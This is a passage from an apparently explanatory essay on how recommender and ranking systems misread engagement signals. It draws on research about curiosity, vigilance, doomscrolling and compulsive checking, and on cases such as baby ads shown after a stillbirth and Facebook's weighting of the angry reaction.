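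Golman and colleagues tested the model in five online experiments with 2,361 people. In the first, participants tried to solve picture puzzles and could earn $2 by solving three in a row. Only 20 percent of people in a pretest had solved the last puzzle. Afterwards, participants learned whether they had won the money and could ask to see the solution to the last puzzle. To get it, they had to click "YES" ten times, but they didn't know how many clicks it would take and could leave at any point. They had come from a website that offered other paid tasks, so clicking took time they could have spent earning money.

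By then the solution could not earn anyone money, but people still worked for it. They worked harder when the last puzzle was usually the only one that had kept them from the bonus than when they had probably failed other puzzles too. In a second experiment, with 157 people, those who could ask for the solution right away wanted it more than those who had to wait until the next day. In the other three experiments, people were offered their own test scores. Importance and recency again increased demand, and people were keener to see a score when they expected it to be good.

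The clicks on "YES" do reveal a preference for the solution, because people gave up time to see it. An observer who inferred a liking for picture puzzles and sent the participants more of them would have misunderstood that preference. The experiment with a delay also shows that curiosity can fade when nobody has answered the question, which makes it harder to tell from a drop in viewing whether an answer had an effect.

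### A measure of curiosity for recommender systems

Loewenstein described curiosity in words, and a recommender needs numbers. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, proposed a formula for how curious a given person will be about a given item, which a site can compute from her viewing history without asking her anything. They represent each video as a point in an abstract space, with similar videos close together, and place the viewer's current state of knowledge in the same space. They then calculate three quantities:

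- The information gap, g, is the distance between the viewer's state and the video, and it stands for how much she has yet to learn about it.
- The surrounding context, f, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many videos near this one she has already watched. The first few raise it most.
- The reference gap, τ, is the size of gap she has grown used to, averaged over what she has watched, with recent videos counting for more.

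Li and Tuzhilin restate Loewenstein's theory as five axioms. The first, gap relativity, states that curiosity depends only on the information gap, what the viewer knows around the item (the context), and the size of gap she is used to (the reference gap). A famous film and an obscure one with the same three values therefore make her equally curious. The second, perceivability, states that a viewer with no context feels no curiosity, and that curiosity fades away as the gap becomes very large. The third states that the more context a viewer has, the smaller the gap that makes her most curious. A film scholar may care about how two directors shot the same scene, while a newcomer needs a bigger contrast to notice that there is anything to learn. The fourth states that a viewer used to large gaps is most curious about larger ones, and the fifth defines the reference gap as an average weighted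 toward recent viewing.

Infinitely many formulas satisfy the five axioms. To arrive at one, Li and Tuzhilin add four conditions on the shape of the curve, which they chose largely for simplicity, and prove that only this family of formulas then remains:

curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² ÷ 2σ²)

The exponential part is a bell curve that peaks when the gap equals τ(1 − f), and σ sets how quickly curiosity falls on either side. Multiplying by f makes the curve taller as the viewer learns more about the surroundings. For a viewer with τ = 4 and σ = 1.2, curiosity peaks at a gap of 3.2 when f is 0.2, but it only reaches 0.2. When f is 0.5, it peaks at a gap of 2 and reaches 0.5. When f is 0.8, it peaks at a gap of 0.8 and reaches 0.8. A video at a gap of 5 would score only about 0.02 when f is 0.5, because the viewer knows too little to tell what it could add.

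The recommender combines the curiosity score with the usual prediction of relevance. A platform sets the weight of each, and the system adjusts the curiosity part for each user according to how strongly curiosity seems to have influenced her past engagement.

Two of Li and Tuzhilin's assumptions limit what can be inferred from the score about a viewer's motive. They assume that the history contains everything she knows, so a woman who has read ten newspaper articles about the group but never watched a video about it counts as knowing nothing. They also assume that curiosity doesn't depend on how useful the missing information would be. The sister, who urgently needs to know what the group does to its members, would therefore get the same score as a casual reader with the same history.

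The information gap also depends on clicking, because Li and Tuzhilin train their model so that the distance between a viewer and a video predicts whether she will click on it. A short distance may mean that she has little left to learn, or only that she tends to click on videos of that kind.

### Reported curiosity and measured engagement

To check the formula against what people feel, Li and Tuzhilin recruited 300 people online and kept the 283 who passed an attention check. Each person read descriptions of fifteen films and rated from one to seven stars how curious they were about each film, how new and how surprising it seemed, and how much they already knew about it. The researchers chose films to cover six sizes of gap at two levels of surrounding context, plus a few with almost no context.

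The results mostly fit the theory. Films with almost no context averaged only 1.41 stars of curiosity. For the other films, curiosity rose with the gap and then fell. It peaked at a gap of 2.80 for people who knew little about similar films and at 1.87 for people who knew more. Among the people with little context, the peak was at 1.72 for those with the least adventurous recent viewing and at 3.73 for those with the most adventurous. Novelty alone couldn't explain this, since films that seemed newer generally made people less curious.

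The evidence that the formula outperforms older measures is weaker. Its correlation with reported curiosity was 0.636 when Li and Tuzhilin used the gap sizes they had designed into the survey, against 0.603 and 0.611 for two older measures based on surprise. When the model computed the gaps, as it would have to on a real site, the correlation fell to 0.598, slightly below both. A different way of representing the films raised it to 0.621. The test of the first axiom is also weak. Two films that differed in popularity and presentation received almost identical curiosity ratings, but the averages were 1.61 and 1.60 stars, so hardly anyone was curious about either.

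Li and Tuzhilin asked each survey participant to name a film they loved and, at the end, to imagine a recommendation as similar to it as possible. Participants reported only 1.48 stars of curiosity about this film. They weren't asked whether they would enjoy it, but most people would presumably expect to like something close to a favorite. If so, a film can suit someone's taste very well and arouse almost no curiosity.

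Li and Tuzhilin then tested the recommender on one of the largest video-streaming platforms in Asia. For a month in 2021, the platform divided 516,201 users at random between its existing system and a version that added a simplified curiosity score. Over nearly 27 million recommendations, the new version increased the share that users clicked by 2.75 percentage points and the share they watched to the end by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, where the average video lasts about three minutes. The company adopted the system and still uses it.

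If each extra click had led to a full three-minute video, the extra clicks would have added only about 0.08 minutes per recommendation. Most of the extra time must have come from people choosing longer videos, or watching more of the videos they would have opened anyway.

The experiment is good evidence that adding the curiosity score increases engagement. Li and Tuzhilin found larger effects among people with longer and more recent viewing histories, as their theory predicts. But a recommender also has better data on such people, which might produce the same pattern. The effect was much smaller for users over 60 than for younger users, and Li and Tuzhilin warn that the approach can backfire with viewers who prefer familiar material.

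The experiment measured clicks, finished views and minutes, which do not show whether users were better off. Li and Tuzhilin did not measure satisfaction or regret in either the experiment or their film survey. Users probably welcomed some of the added viewing, since finding out what one wants to know is often a pleasure. But Loewenstein had named disappointment as a typical result of satisfying curiosity, and a system judged on these outcomes would get the same credit for a video that annoyed its viewer as for one that taught her something.

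Li and Tuzhilin at least asked people how curious they were. In *Join the Chat*, Paoletti, Almeida and colleagues (2025) used "curiosity" to mean whatever leads someone to post in a group on the messaging service Telegram. They analyzed about 6 million messages from 29,196 users and inferred what had stimulated each post from who had written in the previous half hour and whether they had sent text, pictures or links. They did not use the content of the messages. By this method, a member who joins a discussion to denounce it counts as curious, just as one who asks a question does.

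### Recognizing that someone is trying to learn

Outside recommender systems, people often recognize curiosity by watching each other. A visitor who wanders around a campus looking at the signs is probably lost, and a friend who opens only shallow drawers is probably looking for something small. Researchers call an action epistemic if it is done to learn something and pragmatic if it is done to change something. Someone pressing on a door may be trying to open it, which is pragmatic, or to find out whether it is locked, which is epistemic.

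In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) tested how well observers can work out what another person is trying to learn. They filmed 16 players shaking a closed box. In one round the players had to guess whether it held 5 coins or 15, and in the other whether the object inside was a ball or a cube. A hundred other people watched silent videos of the same player in both rounds, with faces hidden, and judged which video came from which round. They were right 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only four observers did worse than chance.

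Observers in that experiment might have recognized the contents of the box rather than the player's purpose, because several coins move differently from one large object. Croom and colleagues therefore repeated it with 20 small cubes in the box in both rounds. Players had to choose between 15, 20 and 25 objects in the number round, and between balls, cubes and cylinders in the shape round. Observers still matched the videos correctly 63.7 percent of the time, and another group did equally well after reading only two sentences about the task.

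Observers could recognize what players were attempting even when the players failed. In a harder version of the game, where only 4 of 18 players guessed correctly in both rounds, observers were right 65.9 percent of the time overall and beat chance on the players who got both answers wrong. In the last experiment, Croom and colleagues asked observers why the people were shaking the boxes, without suggesting any answers, and 75 percent mentioned some kind of search for information. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

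All of these players were trying to learn something. For *Learning or doing?*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) made 216 videos to compare learning with doing. Some players were trying to work out the number, shape or size of the objects in the box, while others were trying to shuffle them, make them collide or make them jump into the air. Observers could tell the two apart even when they knew only that some videos showed "learning" and others "doing". *Learning looks different from doing* (2025) reports two further experiments. When observers had to name the exact task, they tended to confuse one learning task with another, or one doing task with another. They also noticed the difference when they described the videos in their own words.

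Observers consider costs as well as movements. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 adults an explorer deciding whether to fetch a map before searching an island for treasure. The adults judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much he expected the map to tell him. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the predictions of a model in which explorers weigh the information they would gain against the cost of getting it.

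The effort required to get information matters because people often skip information they need when it is hard to get, and check things they already know when checking is easy. An explorer who crosses a mountain range for the map probably doesn't know where the treasure is, but if he picks up a map lying at his feet, that suggests very little about whether he knows. Similarly, a woman who searches for the group's name and opens the fourth page of results is probably trying to find something out, whereas watching a video that started by itself is weaker evidence of what she wanted to know.

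### From movements to clicks

The way a person shakes a box shows an informed observer what that person wants to know about its contents, because different questions call for different movements. To judge the objects' shape, a player has to let them roll or slide against the sides, but other movements are better for judging their number. By contrast, opening a video takes the same click whether the viewer wants to know who leads the group, hopes to enjoy its music or intends to report the film, so the click alone doesn't reveal the viewer's motive.

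The observers also had an advantage that an analyst with a click log seldom has. Croom and colleagues showed them the same person under both conditions and told them that each condition appeared once. The analyst has one record of the woman's week, has no second record showing how she behaves when something attracts her, and doesn't know how many other explanations to consider. Even so, observers in the experiments with identical contents were wrong more than a third of the time.

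A computer can record more than clicks, and finer records may recover some of what a movement shows. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, had 110 adults watch screen recordings of people moving objects in a simple simulated world. Each player was trying to find out either which of two objects was heavier or what force connected them, and the observers had to say which question the player was trying to answer. Seeing the details of how players controlled the objects helped observers recognize those comparing weights. Overall, observers were better at recognizing players who were studying the force, and players who succeeded. On a video site, the closest equivalent might be pausing on a name or jumping back to hear a date again.

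An analyst can recognize that a person wants to learn without knowing why. The curious newspaper reader, the worried sister and the woman preparing a rebuttal are all watching to find things out, and all three may pause on the same names. An analyst who could perfectly separate learning from doing would have some reason to doubt that they watch for pleasure, but still couldn't tell curiosity from worry or opposition.

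### Whether an answer ends the interest

Loewenstein's theory suggests a more direct test, giving the person the answer and seeing whether her interest ends. If the newspaper reader watched six videos to find out who the group is, a clear two-minute explanation should leave her with little reason to open a seventh. A woman attracted to the group would probably keep watching, because people don't usually stop liking something when they learn the facts about it.

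Li and Tuzhilin assume this in their measure and don't test it. Their formula applies only to videos a person hasn't watched, because they assume a watched video leaves no gap to close. A platform could test this with 1,000 people who had each watched six videos about the group. It would show half of them a short explanation of what the group is, and the other half an equally long video on an unrelated subject. If 25 percent of those who saw the explanation watched another video about the group in the following week, compared with 40 percent of the others, the explanation would have reduced continued viewing by 15 percentage points.

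A comparison group that doesn't see the explanation is essential because interest can fade without an answer. Golman and colleagues found that people wanted a puzzle's solution less a day after failing to solve it, although nobody had told them the solution. Viewers also tire of things they like. A designer who showed everyone the explanation would count any drop in viewing caused by forgetting or boredom as satisfied curiosity.

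An experiment like this gives a result for a group and wouldn't show which of the 1,000 women had been curious. The 15 points are also a net figure, because the explanation might have ended some people's interest and made others curious about something new.

The test also depends on giving the right answer. Someone who wants to know why a particular singer joined the group won't be satisfied by an explanation of the group's history, and she may look like an admirer because she keeps watching. The person must also believe the answer. A viewer who distrusts newspapers may keep looking after reading an accurate article. Some curiosity also persists when the person already knows the answer. Smith (2025) argues in *Curiosity and Mental Search* that people are often curious about questions whose answers they already know, and appropriately so. A familiar case is someone who knows an actor's name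 but can't recall it.

The main exception is a topic in which each answer raises a new question. The philosophers Schmitt and Lahroodi call curiosity tenacious because wondering whether one thing is true leads people to wonder about related things. Loewenstein, as quoted by Li and Tuzhilin, wrote that people probably become "progressively more curious about the topics that they know the most about". Someone who learns what the group believes may want to know who funds it, then whether the donors know what it does. That person may be more absorbed after twenty videos than after six.

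Li and Tuzhilin's formula produces the same pattern. Watching a video removes it from consideration but raises f for nearby videos. In the earlier example, as f rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the highest curiosity a nearby video could evoke rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and the gap needed to evoke it shrank from 3.2 to 0.8. A viewer can therefore lose interest in each question she has answered while growing more interested in the subject. If a system counts only how often she watches videos on the subject, her interest will seem never to be satisfied.

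Noordewier and van Dijk (2020) distinguish two motives within curiosity: the deprivation motive, which is to end the discomfort of not knowing, and the discovery motive, which is to expand one's knowledge. An answer relieves the discomfort but may strengthen the desire to learn more, and a person moved mainly by discovery can spend years on one subject without running out of questions.

An analyst can still look for closure by following the questions instead of the topic. If a viewer's interest is a chain of curiosity, she should move on from each question once she has a good answer and rarely go back to videos that repeat it. Someone drawn to the group may be happy to hear the same speech again. A curious viewer should also accept an answer from almost any source that has it, so a critical documentary or an encyclopedia article would serve her just as well as the group's own film. These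 differences are only tendencies, since admirers have questions too, and a long chain of curiosity can turn into a settled interest. If she approves of that interest, a recommender should treat the subject as one she likes, but there is no reason yet to assume that she likes the group.

The worried sister can also look like an exception. Reading a history of the group won't stop her watching, because she wants to know whether her brother is safe. A call from him tonight would answer that, but the answer would be out of date by tomorrow.

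## Vigilance as attention to a threat

The worried sister is showing vigilance, which is attention aimed at detecting or tracking a possible threat. A vigilant person usually hopes to find nothing, but she may watch longer and come back more often than someone who is enjoying herself.

### What it is worth to find out

The value of information explains why dread and desire can produce the same behavior. Suppose a woman has a 10 percent chance of losing $100, and a precaution that costs $20 would prevent the loss. If she can't learn more, she should do nothing, because the risk costs her only $10 on average. Now suppose she can first find out for certain whether the danger is real. One time in ten it is, and she pays the $20. Otherwise she pays nothing. Her average cost falls from $10 to $2, so finding out is worth $8 to her.

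Another woman has a 10 percent chance of gaining $100, but only if she first spends $20. If she can't find out beforehand whether she would win, she should also do nothing, because she would spend $20 to win $10 on average. If she can find out, she spends the money only when she would win, so she makes $80 one time in ten, or $8 on average.

| | Possible loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of the best choice without information | −$10 | $0 |
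| Average result with perfect information | −$2 | $8 |
| Value of the information | $8 | $8 |

Each woman has reason to spend up to $8 worth of time or money on finding out, so an observer who measured only their effort couldn't tell which of them was afraid. The observer could tell them apart by offering to take the whole situation away. If both could find out for free, the first woman would pay up to $2 to be rid of the danger, and the second would want at least $8 to give up her opportunity.

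The two values are equal at other probabilities too. If p is the chance that the danger or the prize is real, the information is worth $80 × p when p is below 20 percent and $20 × (1 − p) when it is above. The value peaks at $16 when p is 20 percent, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. At 99 percent it is 20 cents, because a woman who is almost sure of the danger will take the precaution anyway. On this theory, people should look hardest when they are least sure what to do, which may not be when they are most afraid.

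The calculation gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained, and it counts only information that could change a decision. News of the danger would therefore be worth nothing if no precaution were available. Yet many people follow dangers they can do nothing about, and some refuse to look into dangers they could prevent. The example shows that paying equal attention to a hope and a fear can be rational, but only experiments can show how people actually divide their attention.

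### Bad news in headlines and on video

Some of the largest experiments come from the website Upworthy, which randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, in which readers saw headlines more than 205 million times and clicked on them about 2.8 million times. In a headline of average length, roughly 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

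These percentages are relative. Readers clicked on an average of 1.39 percent of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. The effect is small, but the competing headlines led to the same story, so differences between stories can't explain it. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that a technical fault may have spoiled the random assignment in 22 percent of its experiments. When Robertson and colleagues left those experiments out, their results were nearly identical.

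It is less clear that the extra clicks came from vigilance. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear would attract readers, but those words slightly reduced clicks. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which could describe an injustice or an embarrassing mistake as easily as a danger. The researchers also make no claim about how readers felt. They point out that Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, so some people may have chosen the site because it was cheerful and then clicked on its gloomier headlines.

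Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, measured people's physiological reactions to video news in 17 countries on six continents and found that, on average, they reacted more strongly to negative stories. But individuals varied a great deal, and the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that the difference between reactions to negative and positive stories was not statistically significant in every country. Soroka and colleagues concluded that there is also a large audience for good news.

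Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated part of the study with 97 people in the Netherlands, compared with 1,156 people in the original. The Dutch participants watched reports about a fire that destroyed a Peruvian town, food shortages in Niger, gorillas released into the wild and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. Sensors on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats more. The effect of negative news on skin conductance was less than half as large as in the original study and was not statistically significant, although the two estimates were compatible. Sensors above the eyebrow gave a clearer result, showing that people frowned more at the bad news. But participants reported feeling more aroused by the good news.

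Skin conductance shows how strong a reaction is, but not whether it is pleasant. If a company could measure it in every viewer, it might record similar reactions to the fire and the gorillas. A frown would help distinguish them, but it wouldn't show whether the viewer wanted the report to stop. The sister may frown through a documentary about the group and still be determined to finish it.

### Anxiety and doomscrolling

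Anxious people are quicker to notice threats. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 170 studies in which anxious people's attention was more biased than non-anxious people's toward threatening images or words shown for half a second or less. The difference was moderate, at 0.45 standard deviations. According to *The influence of physical exercise on attentional bias* (2026), people who weren't anxious showed no such bias.

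Where someone looks first doesn't determine how long they keep looking. *Anticipatory attentional avoidance in learned threat associations* (2026) lists three effects a threat can have: it may catch a person's attention, hold it, or cause the person to avoid the threat. In *Eye-tracking evidence of an association between social anxiety and avoidance*, Dietel, Wenk and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 108 healthy women who saw pairs of pictures for eight seconds at a time. The more socially anxious women were no more likely than the others to look first at the threatening picture, but they tended to avoid threatening faces. Both long and short viewing times can therefore be signs of anxiety.

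Anxiety also affects whether people look for information. *A Walk in the Park?* (2021) describes an experiment in a virtual city where some participants encountered a thunderstorm. Those who felt more anxious were keener to search for more information, whether or not they had received a warning on an app. *Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes* (Charpentier, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues, 2022) likewise links anxiety with looking for information when conditions change sharply. Such searches may be useful, as when someone checks the forecast during a storm.

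Doomscrolling is harder to defend. Li and Yin (2026), in *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, define it as persistent or repetitive engagement with mostly negative or distressing material online, often with difficulty stopping. They reviewed 44 studies and found that people who did more of it tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.35), more distressed (0.51) and less satisfied with their lives (−0.25). Differences in anxiety account statistically for only about 12 percent of the differences in doomscrolling, so plenty of people who aren't especially anxious must also do it.

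Li and Yin rate the certainty of all these estimates as very low. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether scrolling makes people anxious, anxious people scroll more, or both. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) analyzed the text of web pages that people chose to visit, in four studies with 1,145 participants. They found that negative pages worsened people's mental health and that poorer mental health led them to more negative pages. A feed that responded to each negative page by recommending another would speed up this cycle, and its designers would see engagement rise.

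Long sessions like these are weak evidence of endorsement, although some people, like the sister, approve of following news they hate. *Impact of Media-Induced Uncertainty on Mental Health* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which uncertainty leads people to check the news and heavy exposure keeps them stressed. But it also describes some news-checking as a healthy response, and finds no clear line between helpful and harmful checking.

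### Looking away

Investors often avoid free information, although in standard economic theory nobody should, since at worst they can ignore it. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied daily logins to retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. The sample was 1.1 million investors, according to Columbia Business School. Logins fell by 9.5 percent after market declines, a pattern called the "ostrich effect". The paper's explanation, that looking at a loss makes it hurt more, resembles the motivated attention in Golman and colleagues' model.

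People who owned only bonds did the opposite and logged in more when the stock market was down, presumably because the fall made them feel better about not owning stocks. According to Carnegie Mellon University, even the investors who tended to avoid logging in when the market was down did log in after extreme falls. They could expect bad news, but they were curious or were watching for a chance to trade.

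*The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014) found a different pattern in the logins of 617 British Barclays customers from 2004 to 2009. These investors logged in more after the market rose or fell, and more still after bigger changes. Gherzi and colleagues compared them to meerkats, which are known for standing guard. The investors behaved the same way at weekends, when no one could trade. This pattern is close to what the value of information predicts, with attention depending more on how much is at stake than on whether the news is good.

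The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Sicherman and colleagues call the British results mixed and the sample small. The sample was also unusual, since 93 percent of the investors were men and all had agreed to answer a survey. They were active traders who might act on a fall, so they may have had more to gain from looking than the many people who leave a pension fund alone for years. Worry alone doesn't explain the British investors' behavior, because Gherzi and colleagues found a weaker pattern in those who scored higher on neuroticism, a trait that involves frequent anxiety.

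Good news can make people look repeatedly even when they have nothing left to learn. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, examined 69,100 accounts at the same company in the days after each investor had bought a stock. Investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the stock had risen the day before. Among those who logged in on a Saturday, investors whose stock had risen on Friday were more likely to log in again on Sunday, although the markets were closed and the figures had not changed. In a separate experiment, investors were 20.8 percent more likely to complete a paid survey about their largest holding when it had risen than when it had fallen. Someone who keeps returning to an unchanged page may therefore be enjoying it.

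Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, propose that people estimate how information would affect their actions, their feelings and their understanding of the world, and combine the three estimates into an overall value. In their theory, people seek the information if this value is positive and avoid it if it is negative.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the theory in five studies with 543 people. In the first, participants imagined that friends and relatives had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said how much they wanted to see each rating. They also judged how useful it would be, how they would feel if they knew it or never knew it, and how often they thought about the trait. All three judgments helped to predict what people wanted to know:

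wish to know = 0.114 × usefulness + 0.123 × gain in feeling + 0.091 × frequency of thought

Each quantity on the right is the number of points by which a rating differs from the person's own average. Suppose the same weights applied to the sister, and she rated news of her brother three points above her average for usefulness, three below for how it would make her feel, and three above for how often she thought about it. The total would be 0.34 − 0.37 + 0.27, or about +0.25, so she would be somewhat keener than usual to know. If she then decided that she couldn't help him, her usefulness rating might drop back to her average. The total would then be −0.10, and she would be less keen than usual to know, even though she was just as afraid and thought about him just as often.

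The weights also differ between people. In that first study of 80 participants, feelings clearly mattered most for 27.5 percent, how often they thought about the trait for about 26 percent, and usefulness for 20 percent. The rest had no dominant motive. One of two equally frightened sisters might therefore watch everything about the group while the other watches nothing.

A drop in viewing is therefore ambiguous too. If the sister stops opening videos about the group, her brother may have come home, she may have grown tired of the subject, or she may have read that a member had died and be unable to face any more. A recommender that treated the drop as fading interest would correctly predict her clicks next week in all three cases.

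### Useful monitoring and compulsive checking

Both a sensible lookout and a person who can't stop checking produce long records of attention to a threat. In principle, they should respond differently to events:

| Event | Useful monitoring | Compulsive checking |
|---|---|---|
| A new danger appears | Checking increases, then falls once the danger has passed | Checking is frequent beforehand and continues after the danger has passed |
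| A trustworthy source gives reassurance | Checking stops until something may have changed | Any relief is brief, and checking soon resumes |
| Nothing has changed since the last check | Few repeated checks | Many repeated checks |

How often a sensible person should check depends on how quickly the situation can change. Suppose the woman who could lose $100 has just confirmed that she is safe. If the chance that a new danger has appeared then rises by one percentage point an hour, checking again after a minute would be worth about a cent. Checking after an hour would be worth 80 cents, and after ten hours, $8. If each check costs her $1 in time and trouble, the check after an hour is still not worthwhile. Someone who checks every few minutes under these conditions is either mistaken about the danger or checking for another reason.

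*The Impact of Threat Level and Performance Feedback on Checking Behaviour* (2026) notes that checking can be adaptive, but unnecessary and compulsive checking is central to obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* (2025) reports on a game in which players had to watch for a predator. Players with more symptoms of compulsive checking were more likely to say that they had checked again just after looking in every direction. They also took longer to come out of hiding. But some of the same symptoms were also associated with skipping checks to avoid deciding when to hide, so a compulsive checker's behavior may include periods without checking as well as bursts of it.

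*Illness Anxiety Disorder* (2024) describes people who seek reassurance by repeatedly taking their blood pressure, consulting doctors or compulsively searching online for their symptoms (cyberchondria). According to the review, these habits reduce distress for a while but stop people from discovering that their fears are wrong, so the worry returns. The search history of someone who fears heart disease would therefore look like a strong and lasting interest in the subject, even though worry drives the searches.

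A worried search may not bring relief. In the experiment described in *Does Body Checking Regulate Emotions?* (2026), women without a clinical disorder felt worse immediately after checking their bodies for signs of illness or flaws in their appearance. An analyst who expected every worried search to end in a calmer mood would therefore fail to recognize some of these searches.

Frequent checking can also be useful to people with a disorder. *Clozapine-induced obsessive-compulsive symptoms in schizophrenia* (2025) treats a check as functional if it helps a person get the right answer. When the task was most uncertain, people with OCD who checked more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.61. Healthy volunteers were highly accurate with less checking. A high count alone therefore doesn't show that the checks were pointless.

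Applying the table to a website requires knowing what has happened outside the site. A platform can compare visits to a weather page with official storm warnings, and it can see whether the page has changed since a person's last visit. It usually can't know that the brother missed a phone call at nine o'clock, so his sister's five visits that night might look compulsive when she was responding to new and alarming evidence. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that investors admiring their gains also look repeatedly without new information, so such repetition points to compulsion only if there is some other sign that the person is afraid.

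### Advertising that misreads fear and grief

Fear can increase the attention people give to things unrelated to the threat. *Negative affect mediates the association between negative news exposure and eye-tracking measures* (2026) describes an experiment in which 42 college students watched 15 minutes of news clips with commercials in between. They saw bad news on one visit and other news on another. The students felt worse after the bad news and spent longer looking at pictures of the advertised products. An advertiser who measured only viewing time might conclude that the products had become more appealing.

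Advertisers made a more painful mistake with Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, in 2018. BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reported that her son died when she was 32 weeks pregnant. She had searched for maternity clothes earlier in the pregnancy, and advertisers had correctly inferred that she was pregnant. Euronews (2018) reports that she then searched for "baby not moving" and for whether she was having Braxton Hicks contractions, a harmless tightening of the womb. She continued to see advertisements for baby products after the stillbirth.

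Brockell tried to correct the system by marking the advertisements as not relevant to her. In her account, quoted in Fox News' *Woman who endured stillbirth pleads with tech companies to cease baby ads*, the software inferred from this that she had given birth and "assumes a happy result". It replaced the maternity advertisements with ones for strollers and nursing bras. The credit company Experian also emailed her, urging her to finish registering her baby, a process she had never started.

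Only the companies could confirm what their software had inferred, but Brockell's explanation is plausible. A woman who dismisses maternity advertisements late in pregnancy has usually had her baby. Suppose this is true of 99 women in 100, and the other woman's baby has died. A system that always guesses a healthy birth will be right 99 percent of the time, so a designer who judges it by its accuracy will see little to fix. Accuracy counts every error equally, although this one causes far more distress than showing a stroller to someone who already has one.

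Facebook's vice president of advertising replied that users could turn off parenting ads in their settings. According to Aleteia (2018), Brockell answered that she had never asked the companies to turn them on, and that grieving parents shouldn't have to search for a setting. She wanted the software to stop the ads automatically, based on what people had already shared. The software would then have to distinguish her from the many women who type "baby not moving" in a panic and feel a kick an hour later.

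## Criticism and outrage as engagement with what one opposes

Critical engagement is interaction with content in order to oppose, correct or mock it. Many ranking systems count it in the content's favor, so a person who writes an angry reply under a post often appears to want such posts. When Gillian Brockell dismissed the maternity advertisements, by contrast, the software at least recorded that she didn't want them.

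Suppose the woman with the rebuttal starts posting. She replies to one of the group's posts to correct a false statistic, and she quotes another on her own page to show her followers how absurd it is. Oard and Kim listed replying and quoting among the behaviors that could replace ratings, and social networks often give them more weight than a like.

A network typically predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

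score = weight of a like × P(like) + weight of a reply × P(reply) + …

The system puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of a user's feed. "Thank you for this" and "every word of this is false" both count as replies, so if replies have a positive weight in the score, the system ranks a post higher when it predicts a higher chance that the user will reply with an objection.

### Facebook's angry reaction

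Facebook users can respond to a post with a like or with one of several emoji, including an angry face. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* drew on internal documents to report that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that posts with many such reactions kept people engaged. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the article for concentrating on anger when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight. That is a fair point about Facebook's intentions, but it doesn't make the formula any better at identifying what users want, because the formula gave extra credit for strong reactions whether or not they were favorable.

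Facebook later reduced the weight in stages, which The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* and The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* describe. Suppose one post has 100 likes, and another has 30 likes and 20 angry faces. If nothing else counted, the first post would always score 100, but the second post's score would change:

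| Period | Value of an angry face, in likes | Score of the second post |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 130 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 110 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Later | 0 | 30 |

Under the first two weights, the post that made people angry would have ranked above the one they liked.

Some Facebook employees saw the danger early, including one, quoted in The Week, who feared a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like. But an employee pointed out in an internal comment, quoted by the Brazilian site Canal Meio, that Facebook counted this reaction four times as heavily as a "less ambiguous" like when choosing what else to show them. Following Zuckerberg's advice therefore made people more likely to see the kind of post they disliked.

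Facebook changed the weight more because of the kinds of posts that drew angry faces than because of users' motives for reacting. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In surveys, users also said they didn't like getting angry faces on their own posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Even so, The Hill reports that Facebook made a last-minute decision that year to drop a proposal to lower the weights.

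Separate penalties for harmful posts had not solved the problem. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they could still reach the top of a feed even if Facebook halved their scores. When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the Post's article, adds that the change had no effect on engagement, which counts against the original theory, at least for anger.

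With a weight of zero, the angry face is ignored rather than counted as a rejection. That seems sensible, because the face doesn't show what the person is angry about. The worried sister might react with an angry face to a news report about the group recruiting teenagers. She is angry at the group and may be grateful for the report, so a negative weight would also misrepresent her reaction.

### What X counts

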